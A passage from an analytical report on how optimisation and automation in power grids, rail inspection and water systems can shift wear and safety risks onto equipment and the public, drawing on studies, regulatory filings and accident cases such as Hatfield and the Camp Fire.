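The calculation also depends on details that an operator may not know. Modern heat-resistant paper ages at the normal rate at 110°C, so the hot evenings would age it at only about 0.29 times that rate. IEC's formula counts only temperature, although moisture, oxygen and acid also age the paper. *The Condition of Solid Transformer Insulation at End-of-Life* notes that the guide's published lifetimes assume very dry, oxygen-free insulation and constant full load, which is rare in service. In a study of real-time transformer ratings, SP Energy Networks, a British network company, calculated ageing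 both without moisture and with 2% moisture.

Sensors can miss the hot spot as well. IEC reports differences of more than 10°C between places near the top of a normal winding, so a set of one to three sensors is unlikely to include one at the hottest place. If the hot spot is 10°C hotter than the sensor's reading, the insulation ages about three times as fast as the software calculates.

### Starts and ramps in power stations

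Turning a power station off and on heats and cools thick metal parts, which eventually crack. Large changes in output do the same to a lesser degree. Kumar, Besuner and colleagues (2012), in *Power Plant Cycling Costs*, estimated the resulting maintenance and replacement costs from the records of American plants. The costs below are medians in 2011 dollars per megawatt of capacity and exclude fuel. A hot start is a restart after a short stop, before the plant has cooled down.

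| Type of plant | Hot start | Cold start | One large change in output | Multiplier if output changes faster than usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large conventional coal | $59 | $105 | $2.45 | 1.5–10 |
| Combined-cycle gas (gas and steam turbines) | $35 | $79 | $0.64 | 1.2–4 |
| Gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine | $19 | $32 | $0.63 | 1–1.2 |

A hot start therefore causes about $17,500 of wear at a 500 MW combined-cycle plant. Suppose a scheduler can save $12,000 in fuel by shutting the plant for four sunny hours around noon. If it leaves wear out of its calculation, it will shut the plant down. After 200 such shutdowns in a year, the operator's fuel accounts would show a saving of $2.4 million, but the plant would have suffered $3.5 million of wear.

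Including the wear is simple in principle. The scheduler minimises

fuel cost + (cost per start × number of starts) + (cost per change in output × number of changes).

Kumar and colleagues produced their figures for use in grid simulations of this kind. They warn that an error of $1,000 per start adds up over 200 starts a year, and that a plant with an underestimated start cost may start more often and wear out faster. PJM's *Plant Cycling and Emissions* quantifies the system-wide penalty of scheduling with incorrect start-up costs.

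Kumar and colleagues stress that costs vary widely between plants of the same type, so their estimates may not fit a given plant. They describe the estimates as lower bounds. The estimates come from Intertek, a consultancy that has a commercial interest in the subject because it also advises plant owners on this kind of damage. The multipliers for fast changes in output were preliminary. *Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators* (Kumar, 2020), a later study for western North America, found that changing output 25% faster added no measurable cost, though doubling the speed at steam plants did.

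The damage also takes time to appear. In Kumar's example, an ageing plant built for steady running goes from 3–6 starts a year to 50, and its parts may take two to six years to fail. An operator judging a new scheduler on its first year would see nearly all the savings and little of the damage.

Worse, neglect can make starts look cheaper. Kumar explains that if an owner spends less on a plant, perhaps because it will soon close, the calculated cost of each start falls but the plant becomes less reliable. The projections for 2030 show this pattern. For small coal plants, the 2012 study estimated that each extra hot start added 0.0086 percentage points to the year's forced outage rate, a measure of how much unplanned failures limit a plant. The 2020 study projects more than twice that for 2030, 0.0194 points, but a slightly lower maintenance cost per hot start, partly because owners will spend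 less. A scheduler that counted only maintenance would treat the neglected plant as cheaper to start, and the grid would have a less reliable plant to call on in an emergency.

EPRI, an American electricity research institute, warns that starting and stopping a plant makes it less reliable, which in turn leads to more starting and stopping. Other infrastructure may wear in a similar way. *Understanding Deterioration Random Effects for Causal Discovery in Infrastructure Management* (2026) estimates that more variable operation speeds up deterioration in one group of pumps.

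The cost of extra wear can be small when averaged across a whole grid. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, estimated that extra wear on conventional plants reduced the value of wind and solar power in the western US by between $0.06 and almost $2.00 per MWh, compared with savings of roughly $85. Wind and solar caused this wear, but an AI optimiser that changes plants' output more often would cause the same kind. Costs can be higher than average for the owner of the plant that does most of the starting and stopping. Kumar and colleagues compare heavy use of individual plants to a flash flood that disappears when analysts add up costs for the whole system.

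### Cycling in grid batteries

Lithium-ion batteries lose capacity each time they charge and discharge, and deep cycles usually do more damage than shallow ones. Suppose a battery costs $200,000 per MWh of storage to replace and lasts 5,000 full cycles. Each MWh it delivers then costs $40 in battery wear. If an optimiser leaves out this cost, it can make trades that earn $30 per MWh after energy losses, even though the operator loses $10 on each MWh.

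Batteries also age when nobody uses them. If this one would last only 15 years even if idle, the owner could run it through about 330 full cycles a year before wear shortened its life. Below that rate, extra cycles cost little, and a scheduler that charged $40 for each would leave the battery idle too often. In addition to a price per cycle, a good scheduler needs a model of how the particular battery ages.

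The owner of a grid battery usually pays for the wear, so it has a strong incentive to account for it. The incentive is weaker when a company controls batteries in other people's homes, unless the contract requires the company to pay the household for wear. The company earns money from each cycle, but the household has to buy the next battery.

### Hatfield and the Camp Fire

On 17 October 2000, a rail broke into pieces under a passenger train travelling at about 115 miles an hour near Hatfield, north of London. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. The rail had fatigue cracks, which form as wheels roll over the steel. Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known for months that the rail needed replacing.

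Better prediction wouldn't have helped at Hatfield, because the people responsible for the track had already identified the problem but hadn't finished fixing it. Hatfield also shows that one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies, giving different tasks to different parties, can fail. Britain had separated track maintenance from running trains, but this didn't ensure that anyone replaced the rail in time.

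After the crash, Railtrack didn't know how many other rails had similar cracks, so it imposed speed limits across the network and disrupted services for months. Repairs and compensation cost it hundreds of millions of pounds, and it went into administration a year later. Delaying the replacement of one rail cost the company far more than it could have saved. Even so, passengers and their families suffered the largest losses.

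The Camp Fire in California began on 8 November 2018, when a worn metal hook, nearly a century old, broke on a transmission tower owned by the utility PG&E. The fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Local prosecutors criticised the company for inspecting the line less often and less thoroughly over the years.

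At Hatfield the companies knew about the damage, but PG&E hadn't inspected its line closely enough to find the worn hook. Drones and image recognition might have found it, if the worn surface was visible to a camera and the model had been trained to recognise such wear. But a program that ranked lines for inspection by how many customers would lose power might have put a remote mountain line near the bottom and sent the drones elsewhere, even though most of the harm came from the fire and not the power cut.

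PG&E went bankrupt and agreed to set up a $13.5 billion fund for victims of this and earlier fires. Half of the fund was in PG&E shares, so compensation for people who had lost their homes depended partly on the company's future share price.

Neither case involves AI, and both are famous because they ended so badly. As with Rasmussen's accidents, we can't use them to estimate how often deferred maintenance leads to disaster. Operators put off many jobs without any harm. But the two cases show that large companies can defer essential work for a long time when failure is rare, and that compensation afterwards may be incomplete.

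### Does predictive maintenance prevent failures?

The most independent assessment is GAO's *Military Readiness* (December 2022), a report on the US armed forces by the federal government's auditor. It concluded that predictive maintenance can work but that the services had not properly evaluated how well it performed. The Department of Defense adopted its first predictive maintenance policy in 2002. Twenty years later, Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) reports, the services were running pilots but still did not regularly use forecasts to decide when to replace parts. The auditor blamed weak oversight, vague objectives and reluctance among maintenance staff, which shows that buying the software isn't enough to change how people maintain equipment.

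One of the better-documented successes involved doing less maintenance. The US Army used to do major services on its CH-47 helicopters after 200 flight hours and again after 400. Military Times' *US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps* (2023) reports that historical wear data helped the Army extend the second interval to 620 hours. According to the auditor, aviation battalions with these helicopters avoided $24 million in costs over six years and freed 6,237 maintenance hours for more important work.

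This could be a real saving, because servicing at 400 hours may have replaced parts that were still sound, and opening up a machine can introduce faults. But the figures cover only money and labour, so they don't show whether the Army accepted more risk. To rule that out, we would need evidence that breakdowns were no more common after the change. GAO recommended that the military services measure the results of the shift to predictive maintenance.

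The most thorough work on electricity comes from New York. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* describes several years of work by universities and Con Edison, the utility that runs the world's oldest and largest underground electrical system, with some data going back to the 1880s. Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues report that analytics made the utility's inspection and repair programmes more effective. Their account is more informative than a vendor's marketing, but the researchers and engineers were assessing a system they had built themselves.

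Prevented failures are hard to count because a crew that replaces a part early cannot know whether it would have failed. Crews can get some idea by examining the parts they remove. If most are badly worn, the model is probably detecting real problems, and if most are sound, the threshold for replacement may be too low.

A better test would introduce the software in a random half of a utility's districts and keep the old maintenance schedule in the rest. The utility would count all failures in both halves, including those the model missed, and keep the maintenance budget the same. Otherwise, the software could get credit for improvements that came from extra money, or budget cuts could hide its benefits.

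Utilities would also need to record every change to the threshold. After a failure, investigators would need those records to tell whether the model had underestimated the risk or a manager had raised the threshold to save money. Wilden reports that inconsistent or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use of AI in the industry.

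## Can automated track inspection replace human inspection?

Automated systems measure the shape of railway track far better than people can, but they miss most other kinds of fault. Even the American railways that want to rely on them more still plan to send out inspectors, though less often. Since December 2025, the US regulator has let railways halve the number of visual inspections on busy track if they also measure it automatically every month. As with raising a threshold in predictive maintenance, the operator saves money immediately, while train crews, passengers and people living beside the line may be harmed if a fault goes unnoticed.

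Most of the evidence comes from railway test programmes, government documents and accident reports, and little of it involves machine learning.

### What geometry measurement detects

*Track geometry measurement* is the automated measurement of a track's gauge, alignment and level from a moving vehicle. The Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) defines the main quantities. Gauge is the distance between the rails, alignment is how straight they are, crosslevel is their difference in height, and profile is how level they are along the track. If the rails spread too far apart, a wheel can drop between them, and if the track twists, a wheel can climb over the rail.

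US rules sort track into classes by speed, and faster track has to meet tighter geometry limits. A geometry defect is a place where the track no longer meets the limits for its class, so trains would have to slow down to the speed for a lower class. This section calls a defect serious if trains would have to slow down by two or more classes.

Older measuring systems ride in special cars with their own crews. Newer ones sit on a boxcar or locomotive in an ordinary train, so they can measure the track often without taking up extra space on the line. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) told Congress in *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) that every railway's test programme used optical and inertial sensors. Optical sensors locate the rails without touching them, and inertial sensors record how the vehicle is moving. A computer combines the readings and flags any that break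 a limit.

None of this needs machine learning, which the FRA associates mainly with other tools, such as software that searches photographs of the track for damaged parts. In 2023 the agency thought these newer tools had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as the required visual inspections. Railways can also use predictive models to find places where the track geometry is getting worse, but the American dispute is mostly about replacing visual inspections with instruments.

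The instruments are very good at this one task. The FRA found that the railway BNSF's automated system identified 200 defects for every one found by visual inspection, according to a court's summary cited in *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025), a request to the FRA from the Association of American Railroads (AAR). These were presumably geometry defects, which are often too small for a person in a passing truck to see.

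### Which faults does it miss?

A geometry system doesn't check for a missing spike, a rotten tie (one of the beams that hold the rails in place) or a tree across the line. In testimony quoted by the train crews' union SMART-TD (2025), Tony Cardwell, president of the track workers' union BMWED, told Congress that human inspectors look for 27 types of defect and that automated inspection can detect only about 27% of them, or roughly seven. That leaves about 20 undetected. In a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025), twelve senators give a slightly lower figure of 17 kinds of fault other than geometry.

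Cardwell's percentage gives every type of defect equal weight, so it overstates the gap if the seven detectable types cause most derailments and understates it if they cause few. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) quotes a stronger claim from a BMWED publication, that automated systems can detect only 26% of all track-related defects. Seven out of 27 is 26%, so the union probably presented a share of defect types as a share of defects.

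Norfolk Southern (2025), a railway that supported the AAR's request, replies that many other faults eventually show up in the track geometry, for example when a rotten tie lets the rails move. It adds that railways have better ways than routine patrols to find the rest. The signal system detects most broken rails, X-ray equipment finds decay inside ties, and the rules still require special inspections after storms and floods.

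This argument is strongest for broken rails. During the railway's 18-month test, inspectors on required patrols found none. The signal system detected most of them, and other equipment or staff doing other work, such as a welder, found the rest. The argument is weaker for ties and fastenings, because track can keep its shape until shortly before it fails. The FRA also doesn't require railways to X-ray their ties as a condition of inspecting less often.

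Switches, which move trains from one track to another, are a larger gap in automated inspection. The monthly automated runs don't have to cover crossovers or diverging routes, so railways still need people to inspect much of this equipment. Norfolk Southern argues that less frequent patrols gave its inspectors more time for switches and crossings, which accounted for 89% of the defects they found, up from 75%. But that share would also rise if inspectors found fewer defects elsewhere, and the railway doesn't give the underlying numbers. The FRA's waiver doesn't require railways to use the time they save to inspect switches.

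The FRA told Congress in 2023 that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect in its safety rules.

### From test programmes to a request for fewer inspections

From 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let six of the largest freight railways test automated measurement with less frequent visual inspections. Each was supposed to reduce these inspections in stages, but several, including CSX, never cut them below the legal minimum, according to the letter that later granted the national waiver (FRA, 2025). The programmes therefore produced much more evidence about adding automated measurement than about reducing human inspection.

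BNSF finished its programme and moved to a five-year waiver, which let it inspect some routes less often. The FRA granted the waiver on 19 January 2021 over the objections of BMWED and an association of state rail safety managers, according to a letter to the agency (Crawford, 2022). In 2022 the FRA refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern, and by December 2025 it still hadn't ruled on the railway's petition to reconsider. The remaining test programmes had all ended by November 2022.

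Meanwhile, a working group of railways, unions and others met 11 times to look for a common position. In October 2023 the FRA presented its analysis of the tests, reporting potential safety benefits from automated measurement but calling for wider use to assess them properly. The group concluded it couldn't agree, and the FRA's advisory committee closed the matter in March 2024 without a recommendation.

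In October 2024 the FRA proposed to require automated measurement of track geometry at least three times a year on most busy track, in addition to existing visual inspections. Railways would have had to act within an hour of detecting a defect. The agency estimated that the rule would cost them about $123 million over ten years, nearly all of it for 94 extra maintenance workers. It also wrote that geometry measurement "is not a substitute for visual track inspections".

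According to the FRA, the railways this rule would cover were already measuring their track at least that often. They needed a waiver only to send out inspectors less often, not to use the technology or to use it more.

With fewer patrols, inspectors spend less time near moving trains and the line can carry more traffic. Norfolk Southern estimates that a patrol travelling at 15 miles an hour takes up between 1.3 and 3 train slots on single track, so cutting patrols from eight a month to four would free about 5 to 12 slots a month. This is a real saving if the cancelled patrols would have found nothing that other methods miss.

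### What did the FRA grant?

The AAR asked in April 2025 for a much larger cut than the FRA allowed in December.

| | Existing rule for busy track | AAR's request | FRA's waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | Not required on most freight track | Monthly | Monthly |
| Geometry defects allowed per 100 miles tested | No such limit | 4.0 | 2.0 |
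| Serious defects allowed per 100 miles tested | No such limit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time to act on a defect found by an automated run | Not applicable | 72 hours after the run, or 48 if serious | 24 hours after notification, or at once if serious |
| If a railway exceeds a limit | Not applicable | Normal inspections resume after two bad months in a row | Normal inspections resume the next week |

The FRA chose weekly inspection because it was the most common frequency in the test programmes. After the first year, the agency will consider whether to let railways go further. The waiver lasts five years and is open to every railway, including commuter lines.

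The defect limit is demanding compared with ordinary track. The AAR puts the industry average before the test programmes at 5.91 defects per 100 miles. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) reports that its own survey vehicles found 8,452 geometry exceptions over 188,146 miles in the first eleven months of 2024, or about 4.5 per 100 miles. (The two figures may not use quite the same definition of a defect.)

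However, railways calculate the defect rate for groups of lines that they propose themselves. Suppose a group contains five 100-mile lines, and one has ten defects while the others have none. The group averages 2.0 defects per 100 miles, which is within the limit, even though one line has five times that rate. The limit on serious defects is stricter. A single serious defect in those 500 miles, or 0.2 per 100 miles, returns the whole group to normal inspections.

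The 24-hour limit also starts only once a qualified employee has checked the data. The FRA requires this check to be prompt but doesn't specify a number of hours. If it took three days, trains could run over a defect at full speed for up to four days. That is longer than the AAR's request would have allowed, because its limit started at the inspection run. The AAR says in its petition that the FRA's own contractor routinely takes more than 48 hours just to notify railways of a defect.

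A railway could also improve its score without repairing anything. It could lower the speed limit just before an automated inspection, so that track unfit for fast trains counted as acceptable for slow ones, and raise the limit again afterwards. The FRA describes this practice in its letter and forbids it.

Every month, railways must report their defect rates, how far they have reduced visual inspections, and all derailments on the lines in question, with an analysis of any that the track caused. The FRA promises to publish these reports with its own analysis. *TTD Urges FRA To Deny BNSF Request to Waive Track Inspection Requirements* (2025), a letter from the Transportation Trades Department, a group of 40 unions, opposes any cut in visual inspection but calls these terms the minimum that the FRA should accept. The unions complain that BNSF's older waiver gives the public little or no performance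 data, and that the FRA had not produced the records BMWED requested.

### Where does the 90% claim come from?

AAR spokesman Ted Greener says automated inspection has "in some cases" reduced geometry defects by 90%, according to FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. The figure probably comes from the test programmes and waivers. The AAR's petition reports that the defect rate on the track they covered fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles, a drop of 92%.

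The drop was probably real, since a railway that measures its track often and repairs what it finds should end up with fewer defects. But the drop is evidence for measuring and repairing, which a railway could do without cancelling any patrols.

Norfolk Southern's test bears more directly on whether fewer patrols are safe. It covered about 1,042 miles between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio. The railway ran its geometry system at least three times a month throughout the test and reduced the required visual inspections in two steps.

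| Phase | Length | Required visual inspections | Geometry defects per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | Twice a week | 0.11 |
| 2 | 3 months | Once a week | 0.04 |
| 3 | 12 months | Twice a month | 0.02 |

Norfolk Southern concludes that safety improved as patrols became less frequent. But the reduction in patrols probably did not improve the track geometry. More likely, the railway kept finding and fixing defects with its instruments, and the patrols made little difference. The defect counts are also very small. If the railway made only the minimum three runs a month, it found about ten defects in the first phase, four in the second and eight in the third.

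The waiver requires a third as many automated runs as this test had. When the Federal Railroad Administration approved the test in its *Program Approval* (2020), it also noted that Norfolk Southern would continue to inspect for flaws inside the rails and monitor ride quality. The results therefore apply to the automated runs and these other checks together.

Norfolk Southern's best evidence comes from the FRA's inspectors, who made their own visual checks during the test. The railway quotes the agency as reporting that visual defects decreased as the programme progressed. This decrease matters more than the geometry figures because visual defects include faults that the automated system doesn't measure, and the FRA's findings didn't depend on how often the railway's own staff looked. However, there was no comparison with a similar line where patrols continued twice a week, so other improvements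 to the track could explain the decrease.

### Would fewer geometry defects mean fewer derailments?

Fewer geometry defects probably prevent some derailments, but the tests don't show how many. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) reported that no derailments related to track geometry had occurred on any of the test lines by then. Such derailments are rare, so a few years without one is weak evidence. The report's statement also leaves out derailments from other track faults, which cutting patrols might cause.

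In an invented example, track faults cause ten derailments a decade on a network, four from bad geometry and six from other faults. If automated runs prevented 90% of the geometry derailments, they would avoid 3.6 derailments a decade, and reducing patrols would cancel that benefit only if it made the other derailments 60% more common. But derailments may fall much less than defects do, because many repaired defects would never have derailed a train. If the runs prevented only 30% of geometry derailments, a 20% rise in the others would cancel the benefit. A railway that added the runs and kept its patrols would get the benefit without this risk, but would still pay for the patrols.

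Accidents caused by track geometry defects alone do moderate financial damage. In its 2024 proposal, the FRA put the reported damage at $191.6 million over ten years. Track defects of all kinds contribute to about a quarter of US rail accidents, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*.

In the worst recent American case, an Amtrak passenger train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, on 25 September 2021, killing three people and injuring 49. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed worn rail and other track defects, which the railway's inspector had probably missed because of his workload. But as the twelve senators point out, the NTSB also warned that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

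Overworked inspectors might do better with fewer patrols, but only if the railway kept the same number of inspectors and gave each one more time per mile. If it halved both the patrols and the number of inspectors, those who remained would be as rushed as before and would inspect each stretch of track half as often.

Some faults escape both methods. On 29 November 2025, a freight train derailed near Fort Steele in British Columbia, and one of its tank cars leaked at least 38,000 litres of liquefied petroleum gas. NetNewsLedger's *Rail fracture behind B.C. gas train derailment exposes inspection gap* (2026) reports that Canada's Transportation Safety Board found the rail had broken at a fatigue crack, in a part that nobody routinely inspected. A crack like that may not change the track's geometry until the rail breaks, and a person on patrol could easily miss it too.

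### CSX, Norfolk Southern and the Altoona derailments

CSX planned to start using the waiver on 1 July 2026 across more than 3,000 route miles, including parts of its busy east coast line. FreightWaves lists CSX's equipment as nine autonomous boxcars, two traditional geometry cars and one locomotive-based system. Burns (2026) reported in mid-July that the roll-out had begun, in *FRA Expands Automated Track Inspection Tests as CSX Begins July 2026 Rollout*, an article on a site for rail enthusiasts.

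If CSX started on time, its first monthly report was due in early August. No report appears to be public yet, so outsiders can't tell how many inspections CSX has dropped or what its automated runs have found.

Derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, drew attention to Norfolk Southern's part in the waiver. WPSU's *See video* (2026) reports that about 65 cars derailed on 6 February, 17 on 7 March and 12 on 11 August. A fourth derailment followed on 23 October. Kibler (2026), in *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps*, puts the year's total at 100 cars or more. John Joyce, the local congressman, asked the railway why its routine inspections hadn't found the problem.

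BMWED says the waiver took effect on this track on 2 August, before the last two derailments. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it hadn't reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated runs only as a supplement. If that is true, the waiver can't have caused either derailment by reducing visual inspections. The first two derailments happened before the waiver took effect, and according to WPSU, one was due to the track and the other had a mechanical cause.

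The monthly reports must give the date of every visual inspection, which should let the FRA check the railway's reply. They must also give the cause of any derailment due to the track, which is more than the public usually gets. The FRA doesn't normally investigate a derailment unless someone dies or is seriously hurt, and Norfolk Southern itself supplied the causes of the first two derailments.

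Norfolk Southern's defence also means that its Altoona track can't show whether fewer inspections are safe. The FRA wrote in its letter that a railway's data can't support reducing visual inspections if the railway doesn't reduce them. Railways also get the waiver whether or not they collect evidence for the AAR's other claims, such as fewer injuries to inspectors. When the US Department of Transportation announced the waiver, the FRA's administrator, David Fink, called it an opportunity for the industry to demonstrate what the technology could do. The lines the railways choose and how much they measure will partly determine whether the demonstration is convincing.

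Congress could also require more automated inspection directly. A May amendment from the House Transportation Committee (2026) would set minimum numbers of track geometry runs, including four a year on one class of fast track.

### The Toronto derailment

In September 2026, the transit agency Metrolinx reported that reliance on visual inspection may have contributed to a commuter train derailment just outside Toronto's Union Station on 2 February, according to CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but the derailment disrupted travel for days.

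The screws holding the rail to the ties at this spot were loose, missing or worn across nine ties in a row, and the rail had shifted about 3.5 centimetres. Each plate had two screws, although a standard from the previous year called for four. An inspector can see that a screw is missing, but Metrolinx found that visual inspection doesn't reliably show how firmly the remaining screws hold.

Metrolinx also measured its track geometry only once a year, and the train derailed before the next test. Monthly runs like those in the American waiver would have been more likely to catch the rail as it began to move, if it moved gradually. They wouldn't have detected weak screws while the rail was still in place. Someone would have had to test the screws, and Metrolinx had let its staff decide whether to use more thorough tests.

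## What does optimised water control shift onto pipes, storage and rivers?

Software that runs pumps, sewer gates and hydropower turbines can cause damage, whereas track inspection software can only overlook it. It may leave a town with less water for an emergency, strain the pipes, or strand young fish by suddenly lowering a river. With a different objective or better constraints, similar software can reduce leaks and keep sewage out of rivers.

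Most of the evidence on AI control of drinking water comes from simulations. Sewers have better field evidence, and the research on rivers is about hydropower in general, not AI.

### Filling tanks when power is cheap

The town's pumping program in the earlier examples uses *pump scheduling*, filling the tank when power is cheap and letting the level fall when it is expensive. Autodesk's *Scheduler Overview* describes a commercial program that looks for the cheapest schedule within limits on pressure, tank levels and water quality. Woodward and Fowler, writing about the English company United Utilities, cite earlier studies that estimated achievable savings of around 5–10%.

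Suppose a tank holds 10 million litres and supplies a town that uses 1 million litres an hour. A rule requires the operator to keep the tank at least 40% full. If the pumps fail when the tank is at that minimum, the town still has 4 million litres, enough for 4 hours. Lowering the minimum to 20% cuts the guaranteed supply to 2 hours.

In return, a full tank can supply the town for eight hours instead of six without pumping, so the operator can move the pumping of 2 million litres a day from expensive hours to cheap ones. If this pumping takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours and cheap power costs 10 cents less per kilowatt-hour, the operator saves $100 a day, or $36,500 a year.

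Customers won't notice the lower minimum in a power cut of less than two hours. But suppose a four-hour power cut stops the pumps when the tank is at its lowest, and the resulting two hours without water cost the town $500,000. The lower minimum benefits society only if such an outage happens less often than about once every 14 years. An operator that pays no compensation saves money however often it happens.

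The timing may make things worse. The tank is emptiest at the end of the expensive hours, and electricity is often expensive because the grid has little capacity to spare. A power cut due to a shortage of electricity is therefore most likely when the town has the least water. (Storms and local faults, which cause most power cuts, don't follow this pattern.)

*Improving energy efficiency in water supply systems with pump scheduling optimization* (Luna, Ribau and colleagues, 2019) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best schedules found so far, to plan pumping in a simulated network. Energy efficiency improved by up to 15% on average and 25% at most compared with the system's real operation, but this gain could "severely decrease" if the operator kept more water in the tanks. The program was also given the day's demand in advance, whereas a real operator needs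 some spare water in case the forecast is wrong.

### Does the water get older?

Draining a tank further can benefit customers, because water loses chlorine, the usual disinfectant, while it sits in storage. The average time water spends in a tank equals the average amount stored divided by the flow through it. If all the town's water passes through the tank, and the level moves steadily between full and the minimum, this time is 7 hours with the 40% minimum and 6 hours with the 20% minimum. The water is fresher because the tank holds less of it on average, so the average emergency cover also falls from 7 hours to 6.

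Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022), in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, describe how human operators handle this trade-off at a real waterworks with two tanks that together hold 16 million litres. The operators fill the tanks before the daily peak in demand, then let the level fall during the day to refresh the water, but keep at least 3 metres of the 10-metre depth for unexpected situations.

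Optimised pumping can make water older if it leaves a tank nearly unused. Suppose the town has a second tank, on a higher hill, that holds 5 million litres and costs more to fill. The cheapest plan might keep it full and draw only 500,000 litres a day, so water would stay there for ten days. If chlorine decays at 2% an hour, about 87% is left after 7 hours but less than 1% after ten days.

The operator can prevent this with a constraint on water age or chlorine. In simulations of the C-Town test network, *Fast Pump Scheduling Method for Optimum Energy Cost* found schedules that took account of both chlorine and energy costs. Variable-speed pumps also improved water quality.

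### Pump starts and pressure surges

Starting or stopping a pump abruptly sends a pressure wave along the pipe. The largest change in pressure is

ΔP = ρ × a × Δv,

where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of the wave, and Δv is the change in the water's speed. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and the wave travels at roughly 1,000 metres a second in a metal pipe. If the flow changes by half a metre a second, the pressure changes by 500,000 pascals, or 5 bar, which is about as much as the normal pressure in many water mains.

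One such surge rarely breaks a sound pipe, but repeated surges can enlarge small cracks until the pipe bursts. This is fatigue, the process that weakened the rail at Hatfield. A burst floods the street and leaves nearby customers without water. (Frequent starts wear out the motors as well.)

How abruptly a pump starts can affect fatigue damage more than how often it starts. Engineers often assume that fatigue damage to welded steel rises with the cube of the change in stress. On that assumption, a gentle start that halves the surge does an eighth of the damage, so six gentle starts a day do less damage than one abrupt start. Variable-speed pumps and slow-closing valves allow gentler operation, but an optimiser whose objective includes only electricity does not reward it.

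At the waterworks that Donâncio and colleagues describe, operators generally use each pump at most once a day, partly to protect the equipment. Software that can revise its plan every 15 minutes could switch pumps up to 96 times a day.

### What have the learning systems achieved?

*Reinforcement learning* trains software by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose actions that earn a high score. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried this on a simulation of one utility's network, with six pump and valve stations, six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. They work for Autodesk, which sells software to water utilities.

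| Test | Control | Violations of tank limits | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 cases | Historical operation | 9,493 | – |
| 330 cases | Software scored on tank limits only | 661 | 1.1% higher |
| 330 cases | Software scored on tank limits and cost | 1,192 | 0.2% lower |
| 40 cases | Historical operation | 1,185 | – |
| 40 cases | Limits and cost, new action every 15 minutes | 239 | 0.56% lower |
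| 40 cases | Limits and cost, at most 12 actions a day | 471 | 0.25% lower |

In these tests, the software kept tanks within their limits far more often than the utility's staff had, but it saved very little money. This is largely because the scoring rule gave tank limits a weight of 0.7 and energy costs a weight of 0.3.

The last two rows show a conflict between protecting the pipes and protecting the tanks. When Patel and colleagues limited how often the software could adjust the pumps, violations nearly doubled and the savings fell by more than half. They set the limit to avoid problems from frequent switching, but didn't measure surges or pipe damage.

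The comparison with human operators may be biased in the software's favour, because the historical violations come from a working network and the software's come from a simulator. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that simulation errors can accumulate. They therefore also tested a hybrid that starts from a similar day in the utility's records and uses the trained software for only part of the schedule.

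Their tank limits also aren't constraints in the strict sense. Each reading outside the limits costs the software a fixed number of points, whether the tank is a centimetre too low or a metre too low. Software trained this way may accept a violation if it earns enough points elsewhere. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) takes a stricter approach, minimising pumping costs while keeping a minimum volume in the tanks under every disturbance in a modelled range. A long power cut would be covered only if the designers had included it in that range. (Learning methods can also build in strict limits.)

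*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a simulated town water network where trained software behaved more consistently than simple pump-switching rules. Like Patel and colleagues' results, this still has to be confirmed on real pumps.

*Pump Optimization results* (Canadian Water and Wastewater Association, 2021) describes a more cautious field practice. Software forecasts demand and electricity prices and proposes a pumping schedule for the next 24 hours. Engineers check the schedule before handing it over.

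### How lower pressure can protect pipes

CWWA also describes a system that automatically adjusts pump speeds to meet a minimum pressure. It is meant to prevent main breaks by reducing pressure swings and excess pressure. CWWA gives no figures for breaks before and after, but the mechanism is well understood.

Leakage varies roughly as pressure raised to a power N, which is 0.5 for a hole of fixed size and can be about 1.5 for a crack that opens wider under pressure. If software lowers the pressure by 30% at night, when people use little water, leakage falls by about 16% for the hole and 41% for the crack. The utility pumps less water, and the pipes are under less stress.

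Lowering pressure is a real saving as long as customers still have enough. Because the software reduces pressure to the permitted minimum, that minimum has to allow for fires as well as ordinary use. Otherwise, firefighters who open a hydrant at night might find the flow too weak.

### Moving overflows between outfalls

Many older cities have combined sewers, which carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipes and overflow into rivers in heavy rain. Real-time control uses sensors, gates and pumps to hold storm water wherever the system has room and release it when the treatment plant can take it.

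An optimiser can reduce total overflow while increasing it in one place. Suppose a city's outfalls spill 80 million litres a year into a large river and 20 million into a small creek. The software holds back flow from the creek's district to leave room in the main sewer for flow from other districts. Spills into the river fall to 30 million litres, but the pipes near the creek fill sooner and spill 35 million. The city reports a 35% reduction overall, even though the creek receives 75% more sewage.

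A standard test network has the same kind of layout. *pystorms* (2021), a collection of simulations for testing storm-water control, describes ten overflow points, seven on a river and three on a smaller, more sensitive creek that runs through a park. An objective that counts only total volume treats a litre spilled into either one the same. The designers can instead minimise

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀,

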